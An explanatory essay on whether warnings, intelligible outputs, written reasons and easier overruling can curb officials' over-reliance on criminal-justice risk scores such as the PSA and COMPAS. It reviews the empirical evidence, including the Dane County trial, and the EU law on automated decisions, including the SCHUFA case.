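# Procedural safeguards against over-reliance on AI in criminal justice: warnings, intelligible outputs, individualised reasons and easier overruling

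## Risk scores in criminal justice and the four proposed safeguards

In many countries, police officers, judges, and prison and parole officials now consult risk scores when deciding what happens to people. A risk score is a number or band, computed from recorded facts about a person, that estimates how likely that person is to reoffend or miss a court date. The official usually still makes the decision. The worry is over-reliance, which means following the score when the available information gives good reason not to.

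Procedural safeguards are rules about how a decision-maker must handle a risk score, rather than how engineers build the tool or whether the state may use it. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence for Use in Criminal Justice Systems in the EU*, a policy paper published by the campaign group Fair Trials in June 2020, called for four of them: warnings about a tool's known risks, outputs that officials can understand, written reasons specific to the case, and rules that make a score easier to overrule when it counts against the defendant. Whether these would help depends a good deal on what a risk score is, and it is usually simpler than the phrase "artificial intelligence" suggests.

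### From recorded facts to a band

Developers build a risk score from past cases with known outcomes. They look for recorded facts, such as age or earlier convictions, that were correlated with a new arrest or a missed hearing, and weight each fact by the strength of the correlation. To score a new defendant, someone looks up these facts, adds their weights and finds the risk band that contains the total. People choose the cut-offs between bands.

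The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which American courts use when deciding whether to release people before trial, is the easiest tool to follow because its point values are public. Arnold Ventures developed it using about 750,000 cases from 300 jurisdictions, according to *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* (Severson and Ferguson, 2024). Under the *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022), staff may count only adult criminal and court records, not juvenile history or anything the person tells them in an interview. The PSA produces a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another from 1 to 6 for the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent arrest.

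Take a 22-year-old whom police arrest for a non-violent felony. Another charge is still pending, and the record shows one misdemeanour conviction and one missed hearing in the past two years. With the points in Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), the new-arrest total comes out like this:

| Recorded fact | Points available | This person |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger at arrest | 2 | 2 |
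| Charge pending at the time of arrest | 3 | 3 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 |
| Earlier felony conviction | 1 | 0 |
| Earlier violent convictions | 1 for one or two, 2 for three or more | 0 |
| Missed hearings in the past two years | 1 for one, 2 for two or more | 1 |
| Earlier sentence to jail or prison | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 13 | 7 |

A total of 7 or 8 points gives a score of 5. The same person a year older would lose the two points for youth and drop to a 4. On the separate scale for missing court, the person would score 4 at either age.

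The two scores do not include a recommendation, so each jurisdiction draws up a grid that converts them into suggested release conditions. In Bernalillo County, New Mexico, the grid puts the 22-year-old at pretrial monitoring level 4, the strictest, and the 23-year-old at level 3. Until April 2023, the cells for the highest scores read "Detain/Max Conditions", wording that judges there had seen on and off for nearly six years. The county then removed the reference to detention because the court administration had not intended the tool to recommend for or against it.

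COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial product from equivant, formerly Northpointe. It has 41 scales, many about needs such as housing or drug treatment, and two main risk scales, one for reoffending in general and one for violent reoffending. According to Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), the violence score is a weighted sum of five items: current age, age at first arrest, history of violence, history of non-compliance, and problems with work and education. The software then ranks the total against a norm group of other offenders and reports a decile. Deciles 1 to 4 are low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

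A COMPAS score is therefore a rank, not a probability. Someone in decile 8 is rated riskier than about 70% of the norm group, but the score doesn't show how often people in that decile reoffend. The weights can also produce results that surprise users. The guide describes a 51-year-old man with five earlier arrests for violence or weapons, who was first arrested at 33. He scores in decile 3. If he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16, he would score in decile 8.

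Neither COMPAS nor the PSA is what most people now mean by AI. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk assessment in the courts, concludes that most deployed tools use classical statistics rather than machine learning, in which a computer works out the form of the formula from the data. Researchers who tried to reconstruct COMPAS from outside came close with a simple linear formula. The only machine-learning tool the review found in real use belonged to Pennsylvania's parole board, but its material is mostly American, and police in Durham, England, have used another, HART. Fair Trials defines AI broadly enough to include the simple formulas. Much of the argument about safeguards for "AI" is therefore about simple arithmetic. A judge can check a PSA score by hand, and the main obstacle to doing the same with COMPAS is commercial secrecy.

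### Where scores enter a case

Risk scores are used at almost every stage of criminal justice. HART sorted people in police custody by their risk of reoffending. Some district attorneys in Chicago and New York have used predictive models to focus on people they consider high-risk, according to the Brookings Institution's *Understanding risk assessment instruments in criminal justice*. At the first court appearance, the judge may see a PSA score. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, named nine states, including Arizona and Wisconsin, where judges received risk assessments at sentencing. For the stages after sentencing, equivant, the company behind COMPAS, sells software for prison, probation and parole, according to its *Practitioner's Guide to COMPAS Core* (2019).

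Tools designed for one stage of a case are also sometimes used at another. Northpointe developed COMPAS for decisions after sentencing, such as how closely to supervise someone, but judges in Wisconsin began to see its scores before passing sentence. The state's supreme court allowed this use in *State v. Loomis* (2016), with compulsory warnings.

### How often scores are wrong

A risk tool can produce false positives, where it flags someone who would not have reoffended, and false negatives, where it fails to flag someone who does reoffend. Angwin and colleagues describe an example of each from Broward County, Florida. An 18-year-old who had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter from the street got a COMPAS score of 8 but had no new charges two years later. A 41-year-old shoplifter with convictions for armed robbery got a 3 and later broke into a warehouse, for which he received an eight-year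 prison term.

Lowering the cut-off makes the tool flag more people who would not have offended, while raising it makes the tool miss more people who would have. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of cut-off normative rather than empirical, which seems right because it depends on how bad one thinks it is to lock up a harmless person compared with releasing a dangerous one. Fair Trials wants tools that inform detention decisions to lean towards release.

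In Broward County, the ProPublica reporters obtained scores for more than 7,000 people and checked who faced new charges within two years. Of those COMPAS marked as likely to reoffend, 61% were charged again. Of those it marked as likely to commit a violent crime, only 20% did so. The tool also wrongly flagged black defendants at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Northpointe disputed the analysis. According to the Brookings Institution's summary, other researchers replied that different underlying rates of reoffending can produce such a gap without any bias in the formula, and that people with the same score reoffended at about the same rate whatever their race. Both findings can be true at once. Neither analysis can remove a problem with the underlying data, which consist of arrests, charges and convictions, so a group that police watch more closely will appear to offend more.

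Counting correct predictions is a poor way to compare tools. Where fewer than 5% of people reoffend, a tool that never flags anybody is right more than 95% of the time. Researchers therefore usually report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Tossing a coin would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect tool would score 1.

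In *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments*, Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues (2021) reviewed the research on six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, and judged their accuracy "acceptable". Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the AUC values ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. This means that if a tool scored pairs of defendants in which only one went on to have the predicted outcome, it would rank the wrong person as higher risk in roughly 27 to 36 of every 100 pairs. The tools are clearly better than chance, but their accuracy is some way short of what would justify deferring to their scores.

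The AUC says little about one defendant because it compares pairs of people and doesn't give any individual's probability of rearrest. Rearrest rates within each risk band are more useful. New York State's Division of Criminal Justice Services (DCJS) calculated them for COMPAS among people on probation, where the AUC was 0.71, near the top of the pretrial range. Police rearrested 16.9% of the low-risk group, 32.7% of the medium-risk group and 53.8% of the high-risk group. The tool clearly separates groups, but an official who expected every high-risk person in that study to be rearrested would have been wrong in about 46% of cases.

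New York's check also found that expected and actual rearrest rates matched closely across the deciles. Very few validation studies report this property, called calibration. Without that information, a decision-maker cannot know whether "a 10% risk" means that one in ten such people reoffend.

Sometimes the score adds little to what a judge could already see in the file. In Bernalillo County, Severson and Ferguson found that the PSA's score for missing court had a correlation of 0.25 with whether people missed court, where 1 would be a perfect match. One input to that score, missed hearings in the past two years, had a correlation of 0.22 by itself.

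Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* tells staff that the scales identify "groups of high-risk offenders - not a particular high-risk individual". The company expected staff to disagree with the score in about 10% of cases, because of relevant circumstances that the computer could not register. In those cases, staff should overrule the score and record why, so that supervisors can monitor the overrides.

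### The Fair Trials proposal

Fair Trials published the policy paper under its own name and listed as contacts Bruno Min, its legal director for the UK and international work, and Griff Ferris, its legal and policy officer. Fair Trials' *Briefing Paper on the Communication on Digitalisation of Justice* (2021) confirms that the policy paper was the group's June 2020 response to an EU consultation on AI, although later copies can make the date look uncertain.

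Fair Trials' argument starts from a gap in EU data protection law, which restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If an official looks at a score and then decides, the decision can fall outside the restriction, even if the official nearly always follows the score. Fair Trials thinks requiring a human "in the loop" is not enough, because this assumes that the human is able and willing to disagree, which is in doubt. People tend to give automated advice too much weight, which psychologists call automation bias, and an official whose only duty is to "review" the output may simply approve it. The group conceded that the strong evidence for this came from research on pilots, and that the limited research on judges had more complicated results.

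It therefore proposed four safeguards to make officials scrutinise what the tool gives them:

1. **Warnings.** The law should require that decision-makers learn of the risks of the tool they are using, so that they approach its output with some scepticism.
2. **Intelligible outputs.** Decision-makers should be able to see which factors produced an assessment and how much each one weighed, because it is hard to disagree with a bare number.
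3. **Individualised reasons.** Whenever an AI output has influenced a decision, the decision-maker should give written reasons tied to the facts of the case and say how much weight the output carried. Having to do so should push the official to consider more than the score.
4. **Easier overruling of unfavourable scores.** An unfavourable score is one that points towards a harsher outcome, such as detention. Officials should feel free to decide against it without pressure to comply, but should have to give reasons when they overrule a favourable score and choose the harsher course.

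Fair Trials did not expect warnings to do much on their own. Judges make some decisions, such as those on pretrial detention, so routinely that a repeated warning may soon lose its effect. The group therefore wanted warnings to be accompanied by better information about each score.

The third and fourth safeguards, individualised reasons and easier overruling, are harder to reconcile. Fair Trials objected to a reported practice at Avon and Somerset Police, in England, where officers had to record and explain each disagreement with a predictive tool, because it thought this would discourage them from disagreeing. But if officials must give full reasons for every decision that an AI output influenced, an officer who releases someone against the tool's advice must also explain that decision. The two safeguards are perhaps compatible if officials must explain the decision in the ordinary way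 but need not also justify departing from an unfavourable score, though the policy paper does not specify this.

Fair Trials did not consider the four safeguards sufficient. In the same paper, it also called for independent testing, notice to defendants and disclosure of how a tool works, and said that some uses might have to stop. By January 2021, it was arguing that the law should not allow systems that assess a person's risk of criminality before trial. In August 2021, its *EU Commission 'AI Act' Consultation* response asked the EU to use its planned AI Act to prohibit predictive and profiling systems in criminal justice.

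## What over-reliance is and how far officials show it

Fair Trials designed its four safeguards for officials who give a score more weight than it deserves. Researchers disagree about how common such officials are. In their 2026 review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence so far "does not suggest over-reliance" by judges, and that this should calm lawyers' fears of automation bias. If they are right, the safeguards would address a problem that judges, at least, don't have. The claim is hard to test because most studies record how often officials agree with a tool, and an official can agree nearly all the time without over-relying on it.

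### Agreement and over-reliance

Over-reliance requires both a wrong output and an official who follows it despite good reason not to:

| | Official follows the output | Official overrules the output |
|---|---|---|
| Output right for this case | Justified reliance | Under-reliance |
| Output wrong for this case | Over-reliance | Justified overruling |

A risk score is an estimate, so it isn't wrong just because someone rated low-risk reoffends. A judge who released that person over-relied on the score only if something in the file, such as a recent threat against a witness, gave good reason at the time to doubt it. Researchers rarely know what was in the file, so they usually have to use agreement rates or later outcomes instead.

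Agreement rates can be misleading. Suppose two courts each decide 100 cases with a tool that recommends release or detention. Court A has a good tool and a careful judge, while Court B has a poor tool and a judge who overrules it often but more or less at random.

| | Court A | Court B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that the file supports | 90 | 60 |
| Of these, the judge follows | 90 | 30 |
| Recommendations that the file contradicts | 10 | 40 |
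| Of these, the judge follows | 2 | 30 |
| Overall agreement with the tool | 92% | 60% |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 20% | 75% |

The judge in Court A catches eight of the ten bad recommendations, while the judge in Court B follows three-quarters of the bad ones and rejects half of the good ones. An auditor who saw only the agreement rates would conclude that the judge in Court A approves recommendations without scrutiny and the judge in Court B decides independently, and would therefore direct the safeguards to Court A instead of Court B.

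An official can also agree with a tool without relying on it. A judge and a tool use much the same criminal record, so they will often reach the same answer separately. Researchers can tell whether a score changed a decision only if they know what the official would have done without it.

### Automation bias, anchoring and selective reliance

One possible cause of over-reliance is automation bias, in which people trust automated advice too much and stop looking for contrary information. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (Kazim and Tomlinson, 2023) traces the idea to research on cockpit crews and describes two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the system raised no alert, as when a custody officer overlooks a suspect's threats because the tool rated the suspect low-risk. In a commission error, the person acts on bad advice, as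 when the officer detains someone on a high score despite papers showing that the score counts another man's conviction.

Officials can over-rely on a tool without any such bias. An officer may know that a score is wrong and follow it anyway, because departing from it requires a supervisor's signature or because nobody is blamed for following the tool. Telling that officer the tool's error rate would change little.

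Anchoring is the tendency of a number to pull a later judgment towards it, whatever the number's source. A judge who would move as far towards a prosecutor's figure as towards an algorithm's has no special trust in machines, but may still be over-relying on the algorithm.

Selective reliance means following the output for some groups or some kinds of result but not for others. An average agreement rate can hide it. For example, a judge who accepts all high scores for black defendants but only half of those for white defendants will have a moderate overall rate.

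Under-reliance is the opposite failure, in which an official rejects an output that the file supports. Psychologists have found that people often stop using an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, a tendency they call algorithm aversion. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), a study of child welfare staff, suggests that the type of task helps determine whether automation bias or algorithm aversion prevails. Most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, where a right answer already exists, such as whether an engine is on fire. Algorithm aversion appears mostly in research on forecasting, where every method makes visible mistakes, and risk scores are a type of forecast.

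The strongest evidence for automation bias may not apply as well to criminal justice. Kazim and Tomlinson cite a 2012 review of 74 papers that called the bias a "fairly robust and generic effect" across fields, but the original studies and many of the later ones came from aviation. Pretrial scores are far less reliable than a pilot's instruments, which are nearly always right, and a judge who uses the scores for long enough will probably notice that they are sometimes wrong.

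### The randomised trial in Dane County

The best evidence on judges comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where researchers from Harvard's Access to Justice Lab ran a randomised trial of the PSA between mid-2017 and the end of 2019. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the set-up. Court staff calculated the PSA for every arrested person. If the case number was even, the judge at the first hearing received a printout with the scores, the criminal history behind them and a recommendation. If it was odd, the judge received none of this. The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and often heard from the lawyers about the person's job, family and record.

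The tool recommended either a "signature bond" (release on a signed promise to return) or cash bail (release only after depositing money). Staff calculated the recommendation even when the judge didn't see it, so the researchers could measure how often judge and tool agreed by coincidence. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) gives the counts for 1,891 cases in the interim data, from which the percentages below are calculated.

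| Judge agreed with the PSA's recommendation | PSA hidden | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 69.9% (659 of 943) | 75.5% (716 of 948) |
| PSA recommended a signature bond | 85.1% (510 of 599) | 88.6% (543 of 613) |
| PSA recommended cash bail | 43.3% (149 of 344) | 51.6% (173 of 335) |

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges who received the PSA followed it 70% of the time. In the trial's own counts, that figure is 75.5%, and 70% is the rate at which the judge's decisions matched the PSA's recommendation when the judge had not seen it. Seeing the PSA raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. The judge hardly deferred to the PSA, rejecting nearly half of its recommendations for cash bail even after seeing them.

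The judge granted 705 signature bonds in each group, but the PSA seems to have changed who received them. Imai and colleagues found tentative signs that the PSA led to more lenient decisions for women and stricter ones for men whom the tool rated as risky. They found no substantial effect on racial differences.

Did the changes make the decisions any better? Mistakes are difficult to count, because nobody can observe how a person on cash bail would have behaved with a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues get round this by comparing the two groups. Let N be the share of arrested people who would commit no new offence if given a signature bond. N is unknown, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups. A false positive, in this setting, is someone who would have committed no offence but had to post cash bail, so:

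*false positive share = N − share who received a signature bond and did not offend*

Subtracting one group's equation from the other's removes N and leaves only observable quantities. In Imai and colleagues' published counts, the share who received a signature bond and had no new offence was 52.4% without the PSA (494 of 943) and 53.1% with it (503 of 948), so false positives were about 0.7 percentage points lower with the PSA. False negatives, people who received a signature bond and did offend, were 22.4% without the PSA and 21.3% with it. Ben-Michael and colleagues, using slightly updated data, found no statistically significant change in either kind of error for new offences, violent offences or missed hearings.

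They also compared the Dane County judge, who did not always follow the PSA, with a hypothetical court that did. That court would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail, so full deference would have done harm there.

In the final results, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (January 2024), Danser, Greiner and colleagues report "modest changes" in the direction of the recommendations. The change was clearer among people with a score of 5 out of 6 for new offences. Of those, 45% received a signature bond when the PSA was available, compared with 58% when it wasn't. Most of the difference was a shift to cash bail of $500 or less. New offences, missed hearings, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change. The researchers' best guesses are that the PSA classified risk poorly in the county and that bail changes the behaviour of only about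 5% of arrested people.

The figures for score 5 make the trial's results less reassuring. Out of every 100 people with that score, about 13 had to post money because an official had seen it, and the county got no measurable benefit. Whether this was over-reliance depends on the details of their cases. Some may have been borderline, so that any extra information could reasonably change the decision. The Associated Press (2019) watched one borderline hearing, where the defendant had three pending misdemeanour cases and had missed a court date. Court commissioner Brian Asmus called it "a close call" and said he would "go along with the Public Safety Assessment", which favoured release. The assessment's designers intended it to help settle close cases. For the 13 in 100, however, the score led to money bail, and the null result for errors doesn't rule out that some of them had a strong case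 for release.

The design may also have made the PSA look less influential than it would be in ordinary use. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, point out that people like to be consistent, so a judge who sees a score in only half of the cases may stick to a routine that works for all of them and give the score little weight. This account is a model that nobody has tested on the Dane County officials, but it is plausible, and reliance could well be higher in a county where every file contains a score. Raji and Liu also say that only one judge took part in the experiment that Imai and colleagues analysed, although the final report refers to commissioners in the plural.

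### Experiments with lay people and civil servants

Laboratory experiments give researchers more control, but they usually test members of the public instead of judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2019 experiment by Nina Grgić-Hlača, Christoph Engel and Krishna Gummadi in which algorithmic advice led participants to change their predictions in 7% of cases. That figure is hard to interpret on its own because participants who already agreed with the advice had nothing to change. A more useful figure is how often participants followed the advice when it contradicted their own predictions.

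Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, directly measured how a risk score influences people's estimates. They recruited 554 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and asked each person to estimate how likely 25 real defendants were to be rearrested or miss court if released. Everyone saw a short profile of each defendant, including race and sex. A randomly chosen group also saw a risk score from a model about as accurate as the PSA or COMPAS.

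The researchers defined the score's influence on predictions about a defendant as:

*influence = (t − c) / (r − c)*

Here *c* is the average estimate from people without the score, *t* is the average from people with it, and *r* is the score itself. If people without the score guess 40%, the score is 60% and people with the score guess 52%, the influence is 12/20, or 0.6. A value of 0 would mean participants ignored the score, and 1 would mean they copied it. The average was 0.61, so participants gave the score somewhat more weight than their own judgment.

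Measured by false positives, participants under-relied on the score. The false positive rate was 17.7% for people without the score, 14.8% for people with it and 10.1% for the score alone. But the profiles contained only the five facts used in the model, plus race and sex, so participants had almost no information that could justify overruling the score. An experiment like this can measure how much a score influences people, but it provides little evidence about whether they notice good reasons to disagree with it.

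The results on race were more troubling. When the score was lower than participants' unaided estimates, it influenced predictions about black and white defendants almost equally (0.61 and 0.60). When it was higher, its influence was 0.68 for black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. Participants also went above the score in 30.0% of predictions about black defendants and 22.0% of those about white defendants. Much of this second gap seems to come from double counting. Participants raised their estimates for people with more earlier arrests and convictions, although the score already included both, and black defendants in the data had longer records on average.

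Participants could tell roughly how much the score had influenced them, but their ratings of its accuracy had no significant relationship with how it had performed on the defendants they saw. The more confident they were in their own predictions, the worse they did. This is a problem for any safeguard that relies on officials to notice when a tool has gone wrong, though judges may be better at this than online participants.

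The nearest equivalent for officials is a set of three Dutch experiments by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, summarised by Kazim and Tomlinson, with 2,854 participants in total. Participants played school board members deciding whether to renew teachers' contracts. Each teacher had a written evaluation and a number predicting future performance. Some participants learned that an algorithm had produced the number, others that a person had. Participants were not more likely to follow the algorithm than the person in any of the experiments, and in the third, where they were civil servants, they were less likely to. The researchers connected this to a scandal shortly beforehand, in which the Dutch tax authorities had used an algorithm that took nationality into account to select benefit claimants for checks.

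This result is evidence against automation bias in the strict sense of a special trust in machines. Participants may still have over-relied on the number by giving it too much weight, whoever produced it. The second experiment also found selective reliance. Participants were significantly more likely to follow the number when the teacher with the lowest number had a traditionally Moroccan name than when all the names were traditionally Dutch. Kazim and Tomlinson report no such effect among the civil servants.

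### When the score itself was wrong

The clearest way to detect over-reliance is to find cases where the output was plainly wrong and see what officials did. Researchers can't ethically plant false scores in real cases, but software faults and clerical errors sometimes produce them.

One such accident happened in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016 they saw a score from 1 to 20, computed from government records about the family. They needed a supervisor's approval to leave the highest-scoring reports uninvestigated. A technical fault gave the tool some wrong inputs, often zeros in place of real entries, so some scores were too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores staff saw with those the tool should have shown, and found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation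 when the score was wrong, even where overruling it required a supervisor's approval.

Staff were well placed to check the score, because they had heard the call themselves and could look at the family's records. Most of the errors were also mild. Still, this was a real office, and staff often did not follow the score despite strong incentives to do so.

Judges in Maryland did less well, though no AI was involved. Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Piehl studied cases in which someone had miscalculated the sentence recommended by the state's guidelines. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high, but were more likely to go along with mistakenly low ones for violent offences. This comes closer to the definition of over-reliance than anything in the Dane County data, because the correct recommendation could be worked out from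 the guidelines. The judges' reliance was also selective, in a way that favoured defendants.

The Dutch probation service used a faulty algorithm for years when advising prosecutors and judges. It introduced the algorithm, OXREC, in 2018 to estimate the risk of reoffending (minister's written answer to parliament, *Vragen van het lid Struijs*, Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026). In February 2026 the Dutch justice inspectorate announced that OXREC contained swapped formulas and had never predicted the risk accurately (*Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering*, Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026). The inspectorate calculated that about a quarter of the recommendations contained a wrong risk assessment as a result. The probation service has since paused the tool for repairs.

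Several years of ordinary use failed to expose a basic error in OXREC. An officer who sees one case at a time may find every individual score believable. Allegheny's staff could likewise correct particular decisions without knowing that the software had a fault. However careful staff are in each case, someone has to compare many scores with outcomes to notice that a whole tool is broken. The inspectorate's announcement about OXREC isn't proof of over-reliance, because it doesn't establish how often probation officers followed the score against their own view of a client.

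### Whether judges are in the clear

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi are right that judges do not automatically follow risk scores. The judge in Dane County rejected many recommendations. Judges in Kentucky and Virginia also often overruled their tools, and the Virginia tool's influence shrank over time. These results count against the prediction that courts will simply approve whatever tools like the PSA recommend.

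The review's stronger conclusion, that the evidence doesn't suggest over-reliance, goes too far. Officials can overrule a tool often and still over-rely on it a great deal, as the invented Court B illustrates. The null result on errors could also arise if the tool improved some decisions and worsened others. Ben-Michael and colleagues examined whether the judge overruled the PSA in the right cases and concluded "not necessarily".

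The same review also gives reasons to expect judges to take shortcuts. It lists experiments in which anchoring affected professional judges, and a 1975 study that found judges setting bail relied almost exclusively on the prosecutor's recommendation while claiming to weigh many factors. Judges who rely on one convenient recommendation could come to rely on another, such as an algorithm's. On this view, the PSA had little effect in Dane County partly because other influences in the courtroom were stronger, which is less reassuring than the idea that judges weigh everything carefully.

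The overall effect of these tools is larger than one trial implies. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a pooled analysis of 22 observational studies, in which risk assessment cut the odds of incarceration by 37%. That would lower an incarceration rate of 50% to about 39%. More than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, so the figure may be badly wrong. If it is roughly right, officials in some places give scores considerable weight, mostly in favour of release.

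On a fair reading, researchers have shown that the tools modestly influence judges, who often overrule them and sometimes rely on them selectively. Researchers have hardly measured over-reliance itself. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi acknowledge that good studies cover only a few tools in a small number of mostly American settings, and that later work may revise their findings.

### Police, probation and prison staff

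Even the modest finding about judges may not hold for other officials. A judge at a bail hearing usually hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, one of whom has an interest in attacking the score. A police officer in a custody suite or a prison officer reviewing a file has no similar prompt to question it. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which having to answer for one's decisions reduced automation bias, and suggest that this matters for highly visible experts such as judges. Police and prison officers do much of their work out of public view, so they may feel this pressure less.

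Workload also affects how much people rely on automation. Kazim and Tomlinson describe studies in which people relied on it more when several tasks competed for their attention or when the output was complicated to check, even if they didn't much trust the system. Having too little to do can have a similar effect, because people stop concentrating. An officer with a full custody suite and a score based on dozens of inputs has both competing tasks and an output that is hard to check. A PSA score, by contrast, is among the easiest of these tools' outputs to check.

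The direct evidence is thin and mixed. Police in Spain rarely change the ratings of VioGén, a tool for domestic violence cases, whereas Allegheny's hotline workers, who are neither judges nor lawyers, caught many wrong scores. Job title probably matters less than whether the person has independent information about the case and time to use it. If so, a probation officer who has interviewed a client for an hour would be better placed to catch a wrong score than a judge who has only a printout and five minutes to consider it.

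Reliance can also pass from one official to another. Dutch probation officers used OXREC's estimate in the advice they wrote for prosecutors and judges. A judge who gave that advice the weight it ordinarily deserves could have been relying on swapped formulas without consulting an algorithm. A study that measured only how often judges departed from risk scores would have missed this reliance.

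## When human involvement counts as meaningful in law

European data protection law restricts fully automated decisions. It has no general rule against an official giving a score too much weight, which is the problem Fair Trials wants to address. Most uses of risk scores in criminal justice fall somewhere between these two cases. A person signs the decision, and a court may later have to determine whether that person had any further part in making it.

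### The "solely automated" rule

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The Law Enforcement Directive governs how police and other criminal justice authorities process data about crime. Its Article 11 requires each member state to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect, or a similarly significant effect, on someone.

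Both rules have wide exceptions. A state may authorise solely automated decisions by law if it provides safeguards, including a right to human intervention. Fair Trials complained that neither law defines adequate safeguards or explains what the human must do.

The larger gap comes from the word "solely". Read literally, it would exclude a decision from Article 11 whenever an officer had to click "confirm", even if the officer confirmed every recommendation without reading it.

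In guidance from 2017, the EU's data protection authorities said that human involvement must be more than a formality and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on automated decisions in the UK, likewise says that human review must be "more than a token gesture". Legal scholars add that reviewers need enough time and access to information other than the system's output. But neither Article 22 nor Article 11 lists these four conditions (authority, competence, time and information) or sets a minimum for any of them.

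### Two custody decisions

Suppose two custody sergeants at different police stations each have to decide whether to hold a man charged with burglary until court the next morning. The same software rates both men high-risk and recommends detention.

| | Sergeant Hill | Sergeant Shah |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Needs an inspector's approval to release anyone rated high-risk | Can release the man without approval |
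| Competence | Knows which buttons to press | Knows what the tool counts and how often it is wrong |
| Time | 40 seconds | 15 minutes |
| Information | Sees only the rating | Reads the file and speaks to the man and his solicitor |
| Decision | Detains | Detains, because the man has threatened a witness |

Hill's decision is solely automated in substance, because Hill had no basis for reaching any other result. Shah made a human decision that happens to match the recommendation. The custody records could look identical, with the same rating and outcome and a sergeant's name.

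Real cases will often meet some of the conditions and fail others. For example, Allegheny County's hotline staff needed a supervisor's approval to depart from a score, but they still often departed from wrong ones, so such a rule doesn't prove that human involvement was token.

The test has a more serious limitation. Suppose instead that Shah finds that the score counts another man's conviction, has no other reason to detain, and follows the recommendation anyway because "the computer has more data". This is plainly over-reliance, yet a court could well find Shah's involvement meaningful because he had the authority, training, time and information to disagree. The test mainly concerns whether an official could disagree with the output, and an official who could disagree may still defer. Even if courts read "solely" strictly, the four safeguards would therefore still be needed to address much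 over-reliance.

### SCHUFA: when the score is itself the decision

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) narrowed the gap in a different way in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay debts and supplies the scores to lenders. A woman, called OQ in the judgment, asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her after a lender refused her a loan. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

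A German court asked the CJEU whether calculating the score could already be a "decision" under Article 22. The CJEU said that the article has three conditions, and found all of them met:

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the CJEU read it broadly enough to include the result of a probability calculation.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Everyone accepted that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, meaning automated processing that evaluates or predicts something about a person.
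3. It must have legal or similarly significant effects. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

The CJEU concluded that producing a score is itself an automated decision where the score plays such a "determining role". The scoring is then unlawful unless one of Article 22's exceptions applies. OQ did not have to invoke her right first, because the CJEU treats the article as a prohibition.

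The court also worried that a narrower reading would leave people in OQ's position unable to get an explanation of their score. SCHUFA would not owe them one, because it would not have made a decision. The lender might owe them one but couldn't give it, because lenders generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

### Does SCHUFA apply to courts and police?

Some criminal justice scores pass between organisations in much the same way. Dutch probation officers produced OXREC estimates and put them into their advice to prosecutors and judges, who took the decisions. A judge who receives a score from a secret formula can explain it no better than OQ's lender could. Articles 11 and 22 are also worded so similarly that it would be strange if "decision" had a narrower meaning when a person's liberty is at stake than when a loan is.

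However, the CJEU was interpreting the GDPR, not the Law Enforcement Directive, and its conclusion depended heavily on how lenders behaved. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out that it wasn't obvious that a SCHUFA score was a decision at all, and that the court relied on the German judges' finding that lenders drew "strongly" on it. The judge in Dane County often rejected the PSA's recommendations for cash bail, so it is hard to say that the score played a determining role there. Spanish police rarely change VioGén's ratings, so they look more like SCHUFA's lenders.

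Strong reliance will also be difficult to prove. "Almost all cases" describes only how often decisions match the score, so lawyers who rely on SCHUFA in a criminal case should also look for evidence of what officials would have done without the score.

The scoring may not be solely automated either. Some tools require an official to interview the person and grade the answers, so a government could argue that human judgment went into the score.

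If a police force calculates its own scores and acts on them, the CJEU's worry about split responsibility mostly disappears. The force takes the decision and can find out how the tool works, so the question is again whether the officer's involvement was meaningful.

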